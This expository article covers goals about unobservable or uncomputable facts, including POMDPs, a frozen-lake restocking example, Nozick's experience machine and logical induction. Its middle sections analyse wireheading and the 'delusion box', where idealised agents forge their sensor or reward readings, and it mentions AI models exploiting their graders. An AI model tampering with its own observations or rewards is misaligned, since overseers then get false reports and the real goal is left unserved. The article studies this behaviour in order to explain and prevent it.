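# Goals about things an agent cannot compute or observe directly

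## What it means to have a goal about something hidden

A goal is about something hidden when its success depends on a fact that whoever holds the goal cannot see or work out. Such goals are common. Someone who writes a will wants the executor to follow it. A programmer wants a program to be correct on every input, including those nobody will ever try. Most of the theory comes from decision theory, which studies how to choose when the results are uncertain, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and collecting rewards. Both fields use "agent" for whatever does the choosing, whether a person, a firm or a program.

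Suppose a customer pays a company to engrave their name on a plaque and bolt it to a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. The customer wants the name to be on the spacecraft. If a technician skipped the name while engraving, or removed the plaque before launch, the customer would have paid for nothing and would be upset to find out. But they may never find out, because the spacecraft won't return and the certificate that arrives in the mail looks the same either way. The customer can still act sensibly on the goal, for instance by paying more for a company with a record of careful work.

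Parfit (1984) describes a similar case in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. A person meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The two never meet again, and the stranger recovers without the well-wisher ever learning of it. Parfit asked whether the recovery makes the well-wisher's own life go better. A theory on which a good life is simply one that fulfils all of a person's desires implies that it does, which Parfit found implausible. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, a later reply, adds the condition that a fulfilled desire benefits people only if they are aware of the thing they desired. Whichever side is right about well-being, the well-wisher wanted the stranger to recover, and the recovery fulfilled that desire.

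### Utility, observation and belief

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a decision has three ingredients. Acts are the things the agent can do. States are the things outside the agent's control that affect the result. Outcomes are the results themselves, the things the agent cares about for their own sake. A utility function assigns each outcome a number saying how good it is by the agent's goal, and the rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility:

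EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes.

The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it keeps the walker dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it is worth 0 in the rain and 10 otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. The choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If getting wet is worth 2, being dry and encumbered 4, and being dry and free 8, the walker ranks the outcomes exactly as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

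The formula doesn't use the fact that the walker will soon find out whether it rained. It requires only a probability for each outcome and a number for how good that outcome would be, and the customer with the plaque can supply both. The theory also doesn't require the outcomes to be experiences of the agent or to benefit the agent.

An observable is a quantity that the agent, or the person judging it, receives directly as input. Human observables are few and raw. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) gives the examples of photon counts in the eyes and vibration frequencies in the ears. Rocks, trees and cars are inferences from that input. They belong to the agent's world model, the set of variables and relations it uses to represent and predict the world. A latent variable is a variable in this model that the agent does not observe and can at best infer. Inference has limits even for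 an ideal reasoner, which could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of the tree.

Ahilan (2023), in *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning*, describes latent variables as ones that influence the observed variables, which is why an agent can infer them. This is usually the case, but the plaque is an exception. After the launch, the engraving influences nothing that the customer will ever see, so all the customer's evidence about it, such as the firm's reputation, comes from before the launch. The engraving is also latent only for the customer, since the engraver saw it. Variables are latent relative to a particular agent, and many confusions about hidden goals come from not specifying which one.

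What the agent has in place of the facts is a belief: a probability distribution over the latent variables, given what it has observed.

### Hidden states and a sequence of choices

Most goals take more than one decision. The standard model for a series of decisions with hidden facts is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot that has to find its way around a large office building. The robot has a map but does not know where on the map it is. Corridors look alike, the sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner, and the motors overshoot or fail to respond. A POMDP describes a problem like this with six parts:

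- **States**: the ways the world might be. For the robot, these are its possible positions. The agent does not observe the state.
- **Actions**: what the agent can do, such as move or turn.
- **Transitions**: for each state and action, the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier.
- **Observations**: the inputs the agent can receive.
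- **An observation function**: for each action and the state it leads to, the probability of each observation. A bad sensor is one for which different states produce much the same observations.
- **Rewards**: for each state and action, a number saying how good that step is.

The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Since it cannot see the state, it must choose actions based on its belief about the state, which it revises after each step.

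Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example in which a robot moves along a row of four squares, running west to east. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot the opposite way. If the robot runs into the wall at either end, it stays put. At the start, it assigns probability one third to being in each of the three squares other than the goal. It then moves east and does not see the goal.

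The revision has two stages. The first is to push the old probabilities through the transitions, which gives 0.067 for the first square, 0.3 for the second, 0.333 for the goal and 0.3 for the fourth. The second is to bring in the observation. The robot would have seen the goal if it were there, so the goal drops to zero, and the rest, rescaled to add up to 1, become 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east with no goal in sight they are 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot's model now makes it fairly likely that the robot is at the far east end, although every view it has had was the same blank square. In general the new belief b′ in a state s′, after action a and observation o, is

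b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

where T is the transition probability, O is the observation probability, the sum runs over the old states s, and the division does the rescaling.

An agent with a belief about the hidden state can still use the expected utility rule. The value of an action's immediate reward is the average of R(s, a), the reward for doing a in state s, weighted by the probability the belief gives each state. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that this average is the true expected reward, because the belief comes from a correct model of the transitions and observations and its probabilities are therefore the true ones. On this account, the agent is not rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state. The argument is sound, but it depends entirely on the model being correct. An agent whose model of its sensors made good states seem more likely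 than they are would overestimate its expected reward.

Nothing in the six parts of a POMDP above puts the reward among the observations, though many writers assume that a POMDP hides the state but shows the agent its reward. Ahilan's agent receives an observation and a reward at every step, and *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) uses this assumption to distinguish POMDPs from its own framework, in which the reward may go unobserved. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) keeps the POMDP and allows the reward to be imperceptible. The version with a visible reward is a special case of Kosoy's, because a designer can always include the reward in the observation. Kosoy's reading is the one that fits the plaque, because it allows a reward to exist and count without ever reaching the agent as input.

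### Four ways for a target to be out of reach

"Hidden" covers several different obstacles, and what helps with one can be useless against another.

In the plaque and Parfit's stranger examples, the agent never observes the target. Kosoy gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. Alice usually can't see the result when it happens, and she may never see it. Other people may be able to see it, so the obstacle comes from Alice's position rather than from the target itself.

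Other targets can be observed, but observing them takes time or money, or lowers the agent's reward. Mohammedalamen and Bowling describe a household robot that waters plants. A person or a soil sensor could tell it after each watering whether the plant needed water, but people do not have the time, and a sensor for every pot may cost more than it is worth. The robot should still water properly when the owners are away and no one is there to score it. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a large reward is behind the other. The agent may listen before opening a door. Each listen reduces its reward by 1 and is right 85% of the time, while opening the wrong door reduces its reward by 100. POMDPs treat listening as an action like any other. This suits real life, where almost every action both changes the agent's situation and gives it information.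 A robot that walks into a dead end, for example, has changed its position and learned something about the map.

A target can also be out of reach because the agent lacks the computation to find it, even when no observation is missing. *Bounded Rationality*, a text on decision theory, offers the reader £100 for giving the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer is 181 and 457. The question contains everything that determines the answer, and saying it is easy, but the reader hasn't done the calculation. Similarly, a program's code may be fully visible and settle whether the program is correct on every input, while checking this takes more computation than anyone can carry out. In POMDPs, the formula for revising a belief is exact, but Ahilan notes that keeping an exact belief is computationally intractable for any problem of reasonable size. An agent may therefore have all the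 evidence and a correct model and still not know what it ought to believe.

Another obstacle arises when the target is undefined outside the agent's own world model. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy in fact, and would not settle for believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what state of the world would count as success. A better instrument would help Alice, and a faster computer would find the factors, but neither would help here, because the variable "happiness of ghosts" may exist only in the person's model. The pointers problem is Wentworth's name for the general difficulty of saying what in the world a model's latent variables correspond to. It also arises for ordinary things, such as trees and other people's happiness, whenever one agent has to serve the goals of another that pictures the world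 differently.

### A lake under ice

Suppose a warden looks after the fish in a frozen lake. The fish are either healthy or depleted, but the warden cannot see them through the ice. Based on past winters, the warden believes they are healthy with probability 0.6 and depleted with probability 0.4. The warden can leave the lake alone or restock it. Leaving it alone is worth 10 if the fish are healthy and 0 if they are depleted. Restocking is worth 8 if they are depleted, because it rescues the lake, but only 4 if they are healthy, because it wastes money and crowds the fish.

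| | Healthy (0.6) | Depleted (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Restock | 4 | 8 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6 |

Leaving the fish alone has the higher expected utility, so the warden should do that, even though there is a 40% chance that it is the wrong choice and the warden may never learn whether it was.

The warden can also order a sonar survey through the ice. Whether the fish are healthy or depleted, the survey reports their condition correctly with probability 0.8. In POMDP terms, the condition of the fish is the hidden state, the sonar report is an observation, and the 0.8 is part of the observation function. The survey does not affect the fish. The utilities in the table depend on the fish and the warden's action, so a report of "healthy" has no value of its own. This is a toy example, but people have used POMDPs for similar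 problems. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012), a textbook chapter, mentions managing invasive species and planning medical treatment.

With the sonar, the warden can observe the condition of the fish, but only imperfectly and at a cost. If the sonar breaks and the ice never clears, the warden never observes their condition. The table stays the same, and so does the warden's best choice between leaving and restocking.

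That choice is close. If p is the probability that the fish are healthy, leaving them alone is worth 10p and restocking is worth 4p + 8(1 − p), or 8 − 4p. The two are equal when p is 4/7, about 0.57. The warden's probability of 0.6 is just above that, so a single report of "depleted" is enough to reverse the decision. The warden might therefore be willing to pay for a survey.

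## How an agent can act for something it never observes

Suppose the lake's owner replaces the warden with a machine and has to write down its goal. One option is a utility function over sensor readings, such as 10 whenever the sonar display reads "healthy" and 0 otherwise. The other is a utility function over inferred states of the world, such as the warden's own numbers for healthy and depleted fish. With the first option, the machine could raise its score by changing the display, which is much easier than changing a lake full of fish. An engineer might still prefer that option because the machine can calculate its score exactly, whereas with the second it can only estimate how well it is doing.

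### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied this problem with an imaginary "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. The box sits between the agent and an inner environment, which contains everything else. At every step, the agent outputs an ordinary action and a program for the box. The box runs the program on the observation from the inner environment and passes the result to the agent. Observations pass through unaltered until the agent changes the program.

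They asked which of four ideal agents would use the box. All four have unlimited computing power and choose the action with the highest expected future utility. The agents differ mainly in where the utility comes from.

| Agent | Source of utility | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation | Yes, to show a reward of 1 at every step |
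| Goal-seeking | Observations that pass a fixed test, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce observations that pass |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to produce a sequence it can predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let P be its probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P, because the reward is 1 if the box is real. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

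P > 1 ÷ (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average honest reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is 67% sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will do so by the time it is 91% sure. Higher honest rewards delay the switch, but they prevent it only if they are already perfect.

The goal-seeking agent will use the box at even lower values of P. Its utility halves with every step of delay, so if the real goal takes ten steps and three forged observations would pass the test, it will use the box once P is above 2^(3 − 10), or 1 in 128. A reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite the reward and still receive the rest of its observations, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they no longer receive the real ones.

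The knowledge-seeking agent learns most from observations it could not predict. The box runs a program that the agent wrote, so the agent learns nothing about the inner environment from the output. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the best suited to general artificial intelligence. That is hard to accept for most purposes, because a knowledge-seeking machine at the lake would study the fish closely but have no preference about whether they lived.

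Ring and Orseau argue that when the environment can alter a deluded agent's code, the agent is not harmless, even though it has everything it wants. In a simplified version, the reinforcement-learning agent gets the maximum reward for exactly as long as its code stays intact, so its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. They present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", most of which fall short of full proofs. The basic result for the reinforcement-learning agent needs little proof, though, because its utility is a number that the box can set.

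*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement learning, includes a grid world where one tile lets the agent change its sensors so that every reward reads as about 10^16, the largest whole number the program can safely handle. This behaviour is usually called wireheading. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, traces it to an experiment in which a rat pushed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its own brain. He calls the delusion box a precise analogy.

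None of this shows what goals a system trained with rewards will have. Ring and Orseau define their agent's utility as its reward. In practice, training uses rewards to adjust a system's internal workings, and *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that the resulting system will not primarily value the reward signal. That is too strong as an unqualified prediction, since some AI models have learned to exploit their graders, but the distinction between being trained with reward and valuing it is sound. De Font Reaulx, in slides for a 2026 symposium, proposes that reward signals are evidence about a latent quantity of value, and that minds represent this quantity as their target. On that view, an agent places no value on a reward it knows is forged.

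### Hibbard's model-based utility

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) looked for a way to build agents that avoid the delusion box but can still have goals other than knowledge. He starts with the example of his dogs, which are out of sight, probably in the kitchen, and probably resting, since he hears no sound from them. He cares whether they are happy and judges that they are, using a mental model rather than anything he can currently see. Watching a film doesn't interfere with this, because the scenes update his model of a make-believe world, not his model of the real one.

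An artificial agent could do something similar in three steps:

1. **Learn a model of the environment.** During a training period the agent acts in order to learn. It then adopts the program q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, with a preference for short programs. Formally, it picks the q with the highest P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length.
2. **Find the variable that matches a specification.** The designer can't name a variable in a model that doesn't exist yet, so the designer describes it. The description could be words, pictures or measurements, and the agent looks for the part of its learned model that fits.
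3. **Compute utility from that variable.** The agent usually can't see the variable's value, so it averages over the possibilities: u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z). Here z is a possible history of the model's hidden states and u_q is the utility if that history is the true one.

Hibbard's example has three variables, s, r and v, each of which is 0 or 1. At each step, s becomes 1 if exactly one of r and v was 1 on the previous step and 0 otherwise, but with probability 0.01 this result is flipped. The variable r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The agent sees s and v on two displays but never sees r. It also has an override, its delusion box, that can set the displays to any values. The specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and at each step the agent scores 1 if it names that variable's current value and 0 if it doesn't.

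When no errors occur, the variables usually go round a cycle of seven steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (displayed) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r (hidden) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v (displayed) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent can infer that r exists. The two displays have only four combinations, too few to sustain a cycle of seven. If the agent overrides the displays for a few steps and then releases them, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been without the interruption, so something other than the displays must store the position in the cycle. The shortest model that fits has three environment variables, one of them never displayed. Hibbard checked this with a program that tried 1,458 combinations of rules and starting values, and only the correct rules reproduced the pattern. The specification therefore matches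 one variable in the learned model, r.

Since r copies the previous s, an agent that has been watching the displays names r correctly every time. If it overrides them for one step, it has to predict the value of s that it didn't see, and its next answer is right with probability 0.99. After three overridden steps in a row the probability is about 0.98, after four about 0.97, and it keeps falling towards 0.5. Overriding the displays gains the agent nothing, because its utility doesn't depend on what they show. Hibbard proves that it will leave the override off.

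This proof depends on the random errors. If there were none, an agent that had learned the rules could predict r forever without further observations, and it would have no reason to prefer accurate displays to false ones, or the reverse.

In a second example, the agent tries to predict a variable that it can see. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random, so the agent can be sure of three predictions in every four and has to guess the other. Its average utility is 0.875, which falls to 0.5 if it keeps its override on. Although the display shows exactly the variable the agent cares about, forging the display doesn't increase its utility, because the utility function refers to the variable itself, not the display.

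Hibbard proves that an agent won't rewrite its utility function to reward delusion, because it would judge the rewrite by its current utility function. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or change the agent's program and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The 2013 note gives a personal version of the argument, in which Hibbard cares about health and family now but would stop caring about them if addicted to methamphetamine.

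Hibbard offers these as examples and doesn't claim to have shown that a broad class of agents would avoid delusion. The second step is the weakest, because a specification may match nothing in the learned model, or several things at once. For example, "the variable that is not observed" would be ambiguous if there were two such variables. For a goal such as keeping John Smith healthy, the agent has to find both John Smith and his health in a model it built itself. If it can't, it fails or keeps looking.

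The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard replies that agents with bad models will have much simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is true, but an agent whose model didn't distinguish the display from the thing displayed would again be open to the delusion box problem, because it could match the specification to the display and then forge the display. Hibbard's agent avoids this because it has tried the override and seen the cycle resume afterwards. An agent that had never tampered with its sensors might not have learned the difference.

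A further problem arises if the variable in the model is easy to manipulate, as people's opinions may be. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) discusses agents that learn human values and then corrupt the people they learned from. As a remedy, he proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values that people hold at another.

### Taping over the sonar

At the lake, the delusion box could be a strip of tape with "healthy" written on it, which the machine can stick over the sonar display. A machine that scores 10 for a "healthy" reading has good reason to use it. Without the tape, the display shows "healthy" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, so the machine's expected score is 5.6. With the tape, it always scores 10, whatever the condition of the fish.

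A machine that values the fish also has to consider what the taped display would tell it. The display now reads "healthy" with probability 1 if the fish are healthy and with probability 1 if they are depleted. Its new belief is

0.6 × 1 ÷ (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6

which was its belief before. Leaving the fish alone is still worth 6 and restocking is still worth 5.6. The tape has gained it nothing and cost it the use of the sonar.

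After an honest "healthy" reading, the same machine's belief would be 0.48 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.86. The same word on the display can therefore justify different beliefs, depending on what the machine did beforehand. Hibbard's utility function takes in the agent's actions as well as its observations so that the agent can account for having blinded itself.

Suppose the machine could also erase its memory of the tape. It would later see "healthy", trust the report, and be 86% sure that the fish were well. Erasing the memory would be a good plan if the machine's goal were to be confident that the fish are well. But if its goal is for the fish to be well, it can predict beforehand that erasing the memory won't make them any healthier and that its later confidence will be mistaken.

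### The perceived reward

An agent can replace a hidden utility with its best estimate. Let x be the hidden state, o the agent's observations, a its actions and u(x, a) its utility. The perceived reward is the expected value of u given o and a:

u′(o, a) = E[u | o, a] = Σ P(x | o, a) × u(x, a)

where the sum runs over the possible hidden states. To find what a plan is worth in terms of u′, average it over the observations that the plan might produce:

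Σ P(o | a) × u′(o, a) = Σ Σ P(o | a) × P(x | o, a) × u(x, a)

The first two factors on the right multiply to P(x, o | a), the probability of getting that hidden state and that observation together. Adding these up over all the observations leaves P(x | a), so the whole expression becomes

Σ P(x | a) × u(x, a) = E[u | a]

which is the expected value of the original, hidden utility.

We can check this with the lake example. Suppose the machine runs an honest survey and then leaves the fish alone whatever the result. After "healthy" its perceived reward is 10 × 0.48 ÷ 0.56, about 8.57. After "depleted" it is 10 × 0.12 ÷ 0.44, about 2.73. The two readings have probabilities 0.56 and 0.44, so the expected perceived reward is 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 2.73, which comes to 6. This is the value of leaving the fish alone in the warden's original table.

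Kosoy shows that the equality also holds when the agent chooses each action based on what it has seen so far, and for a discounted sum of rewards over time. Kaelbling and colleagues use the same averaging to turn a POMDP into a problem about beliefs. However, u′ is more complicated than u and may be much harder to compute with. Replacing u with u′ also changes the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of an agent that knew the true environment from the start.

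### Is every goal really about observations?

If u and u′ give every plan the same expected value, an agent that maximises one behaves exactly like an agent that maximises the other. So as long as the model stays fixed, the warden's choices cannot show whether the goal was about the fish or only about the sonar readings.

That much of the objection is correct, but the perceived reward depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations. It is 8.57 for leaving the fish alone after an honest "healthy" reading and only 6 after a taped one, so an agent that maximises it has no motive to tamper with the sonar. Even if every goal is "about observations" in this sense, it doesn't follow that every agent would use the delusion box.

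The numbers in u′ depend on a world model in which the sonar is right about the fish 80% of the time. Suppose the owner discovers that the true figure is 60% and corrects the machine's model. The chance of a "healthy" reading is now 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, the probability that the fish are healthy after such a reading is 0.36 ÷ 0.52, and the perceived reward for leaving them alone drops from 8.57 to about 6.92. The utility of healthy fish hasn't changed. A machine with the old u′ built in as its final goal would keep using 8.57, so the two machines would start to behave differently. If the original model had allowed for a faulty sonar and the news had arrived as an ordinary observation, u′ would already have included the right response. The machines differ when someone changes the model from outside, which their designers may well need to do.

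The two functions also differ in what counts as a failure. If an honest survey reads "healthy" and the machine leaves the lake alone, but the fish are depleted, then u is 0 and u′ is still 8.57. We can call 8.57 a reasonable estimate that turned out wrong only if it was an estimate of something beyond the reading.

An agent needs a model even if its goal is only about its observations. A machine whose goal is for the display to read "healthy" tomorrow can't see tomorrow's display yet. It has to predict how its actions will affect the display, just as a machine whose goal is about the fish themselves has to predict how its actions will affect the fish.

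### Wanting something and benefiting from it

Philosophers have asked a similar question about people. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a machine that could give someone any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. They could choose the experiences in advance, and once inside they wouldn't know they were in the tank. Nozick expects people to refuse to plug in for life, and infers that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. He thinks they want to do certain things and be a certain sort of person, and that many also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

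In a 1989 version, Nozick adds a person whose satisfying life rests on deceptions they never discover. Critics only pretend to admire the person's work, their partner is secretly unfaithful, and their children only seem to love them. Few parents would want this life for their child, however happy it felt. The deceived person enjoys these things because they seem real, and wants them to be real.

The tank resembles the delusion box with a memory wipe. Once inside, people would believe that they had written the novel. But they have to decide whether to enter while they still know that there would be no novel, and someone who wants to write one can refuse for that reason alone.

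Nozick also imagines a "result machine", which would produce in the world any result that a person could have produced. If it restored the fish, it would satisfy the warden's utility function completely, but Nozick suggests that something would still be missing, because people want to live their lives themselves. An expected-utility theorist could respond by counting who did the work as part of the outcome. Nozick also says that people desire contact with reality because it matters, and denies that it matters merely because they desire it. How these points fit together is open to dispute. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* gives the machine only four paragraphs, and *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) compares the passage to a Rorschach test in which different readers find different arguments.

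Parfit's well-wisher wants a stranger to recover, and the stranger does, without the well-wisher ever knowing. Whether the recovery makes the well-wisher's own life go better is a separate question. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* discusses several theories of how what a person wants is related to what makes their life go better. Preference-Hedonism counts only the features of a life that a person can detect by introspection, so it implies that an undetected deception does no harm. The Success Theory counts all of a person's desires about their own life, so it implies that deception is bad for someone who strongly wants not to be deceived, even if they never find out.

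Parfit tests the Success Theory on an exile who can't communicate with their children and wants the children's lives to go well. If an avalanche kills one of the children, the exile's desire is unfulfilled, but under the theory this doesn't make the exile's own life worse, because the desire was about someone else. The exile also wanted to be a successful parent, which is a desire about their own life. So if the children's lives go badly because of mistakes the exile made in raising them, the exile's own life goes worse, even though the exile never hears of it. Parfit argues that this failure should count even if it happens after the exile's death.

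Philosophers disagree about which of a person's desires bear on their well-being. *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* defends the view that all of them do. Whichever theory is right, an exile who can send money home has a reason to do so if it is likely to help the children.

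## Goals that are too large or too hard to calculate

In practice, an agent can skip nearly all of an expected utility calculation. An exile deciding whether to send money home, for example, doesn't first work out how well the whole world is going. The formula seems to require this because it sums over every possible outcome, and an outcome includes everything the agent cares about. An agent has a harder problem when it needs one particular fact and lacks the computing power to work it out.

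### Computing only what a question needs

An agent is only a small part of the world, and its world model has to fit in its memory, so the model can't list every fact. It can instead be a generator, a short set of rules for working out particular facts when the agent needs them. Programmers call this lazy evaluation. For example, a program can store the infinite list of square numbers as the rule "multiply n by n" and calculate the thousandth entry only when someone asks for it.

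Suppose the lake's owner has a million lakes, in 1,000 regions of 1,000 lakes each. The warden's model has two rules. Each region has a hard winter with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The fish in each lake are depleted with probability 0.75 after a hard winter and 0.25 after a mild one. These rules cover 1,001,000 variables, and a table of every combination of their values would have 2^1,001,000 rows. But to find the probability that the fish in one lake are depleted, the warden needs only that lake and its region's winter:

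0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.4

This is the figure the warden has been using all along.

Which variables matter depends on the evidence as well as the question. If someone drains another lake in the region and finds its fish depleted, the probability of a hard winter rises to 0.225 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.56. The probability that the warden's own fish are depleted then rises to about 0.53, and restocking becomes the better choice, worth 6.1, compared with 4.7 for leaving the lake alone. News from another region would make no difference, so the warden doesn't need to look it up.

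Lazy evaluation saves less work when a question depends on everything at once, such as whether any of the million lakes is the last healthy one in its region. It also doesn't help when the rules are short but take a very long time to run.

### Comparing actions by their differences

A lazy model would be of little use if the agent still had to calculate its total utility. But to choose between two actions, it needs only the difference between them. Suppose the owner's utility is a sum with one term for each of the N lakes:

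U = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_N)

where x₁ is what happens to the first lake, and so on. If restocking the third lake affects only that lake, the difference in expected utility between restocking it and leaving it alone is

E[f(x₃) | restock] − E[f(x₃) | leave alone] = 5.6 − 6 = −0.4

The other 999,999 terms cancel. The warden can make the right choice without knowing whether they add up to two million or nine million.

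*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a text on decision theory, adds up the utility of a flat in the same way. A size of 40 square metres might count for 1, a central location for 2 and a monthly cost of £500 for −1, for a total of 2. Someone comparing two central flats of the same size only needs to compare the costs. Wentworth's account of the pointers problem assumes that agents use both shortcuts.

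The terms stop cancelling when they interact. Suppose ten lakes in one region are the last home of a species, and the owner values its survival at an extra 100. The species survives if at least one lake has healthy fish or is restocked, so restocking one lake saves it only if the fish in all ten would otherwise be depleted. If the lakes were independent, the probability of this would be 0.4^10, or about 0.0001, and restocking would gain about 0.01, too little to make up the difference of 0.4. But the lakes go through the same winter, so the probability is about 0.3 × 0.75^10, or 0.017, and restocking gains about 1.7, which is more than the difference. To choose correctly for one lake, the warden has to consider the other nine and what they have in common.

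The shortcut can also fail when many small, distant effects add up. After the discovery in the drained lake, restocking was better by about 1.4. Suppose the lorry that delivers the new fish also spreads a parasite, which lowers the expected value of every other lake by 0.000002. Over 999,999 lakes the total loss is about 2, so restocking is now the worse choice. An agent can reasonably ignore a distant effect if it has no idea whether the effect will be good or bad, because the expected value is then roughly zero. But it can't ignore a million small effects that it expects to be bad, even if each is too small to detect.

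### Logical uncertainty

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. The output might depend on a coin toss we didn't see, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which we haven't calculated. Our uncertainty about the digit is logical uncertainty because we could resolve it by reasoning alone, which we couldn't do for the coin toss.

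Standard probability theory doesn't allow someone who hasn't calculated the digit to give a 10% probability to its being a 7, though that seems sensible. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, that is a truth of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect reasoner has to be as sure of the 7 as of 1 + 1 = 2. The usual argument for these rules is that anyone who breaks them can be talked into a set of bets that is certain to lose money. By that standard, not knowing a theorem can make someone irrational, because a bookmaker who knows it can offer them such bets.

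Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker standard based on a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner that prices the share at 50 cents gives the sentence a probability of 50%. A theorem prover slowly publishes theorems as trading goes on. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit its prices using a strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time (roughly, quickly).

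Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys a share every day. Once the prover publishes the theorem, each share earns a 50-cent profit. The trader's profits grow forever, although it risked only what it spent before the proof appeared. Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If the prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true, and their prices are 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

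The paper gives an algorithm that no such trader can exploit. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one, with limits on what each can lose, and looks for prices at which the combined trader would make almost no profit. The traders' orders have to change continuously with the price. Otherwise, there might be no stable price for a sentence such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents", which is true when it is cheap and false when it is expensive.

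A logical inductor's probabilities settle over time, and in the limit they are logically consistent. If a fast program can generate a series of theorems, the inductor learns to give them high probabilities, often long before a theorem prover reaches them. If no fast method can predict the digits of π, the inductor's probability that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10% as n grows. The inductor also learns to trust its own reasoning. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists this property among the main results.

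These guarantees don't include any time limits. No program can calculate a date by which each theorem's probability will be close to 1, because such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues also say that their algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

Someone who wants a program to be correct on every input faces another limit. If the program is correct but the prover's axioms can't prove it, a logical inductor's probability that the program is correct will settle somewhere below 1, even if the inductor checks one input after another and finds no errors. No computable method whose beliefs become consistent in the limit can be guaranteed to approach certainty about every true claim of the form "for every x".

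### When a calculation is worth its cost

A logical inductor has no method for choosing what to reason about next. For that, Garrabrant and colleagues point to work by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, among others, on agents that treat a calculation like any other action and weigh its expected benefit against the time and computing power it takes.

Suppose an agent can win a prize worth 10 by naming the 87,653rd digit of π. A guess is right with probability 0.1, so guessing is worth 1. Computing the digit guarantees the prize, so the value of the computation is the difference, 9. It is worth doing if the time, electricity and anything else the agent cares about that it uses up are worth less than 9. If an easier method could show only whether the digit was odd or even, it would leave five possibilities and raise the value of a guess to 2. That method would be worth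 using if what it used up was worth less than 1, and finishing the computation afterwards would be worth up to 8.

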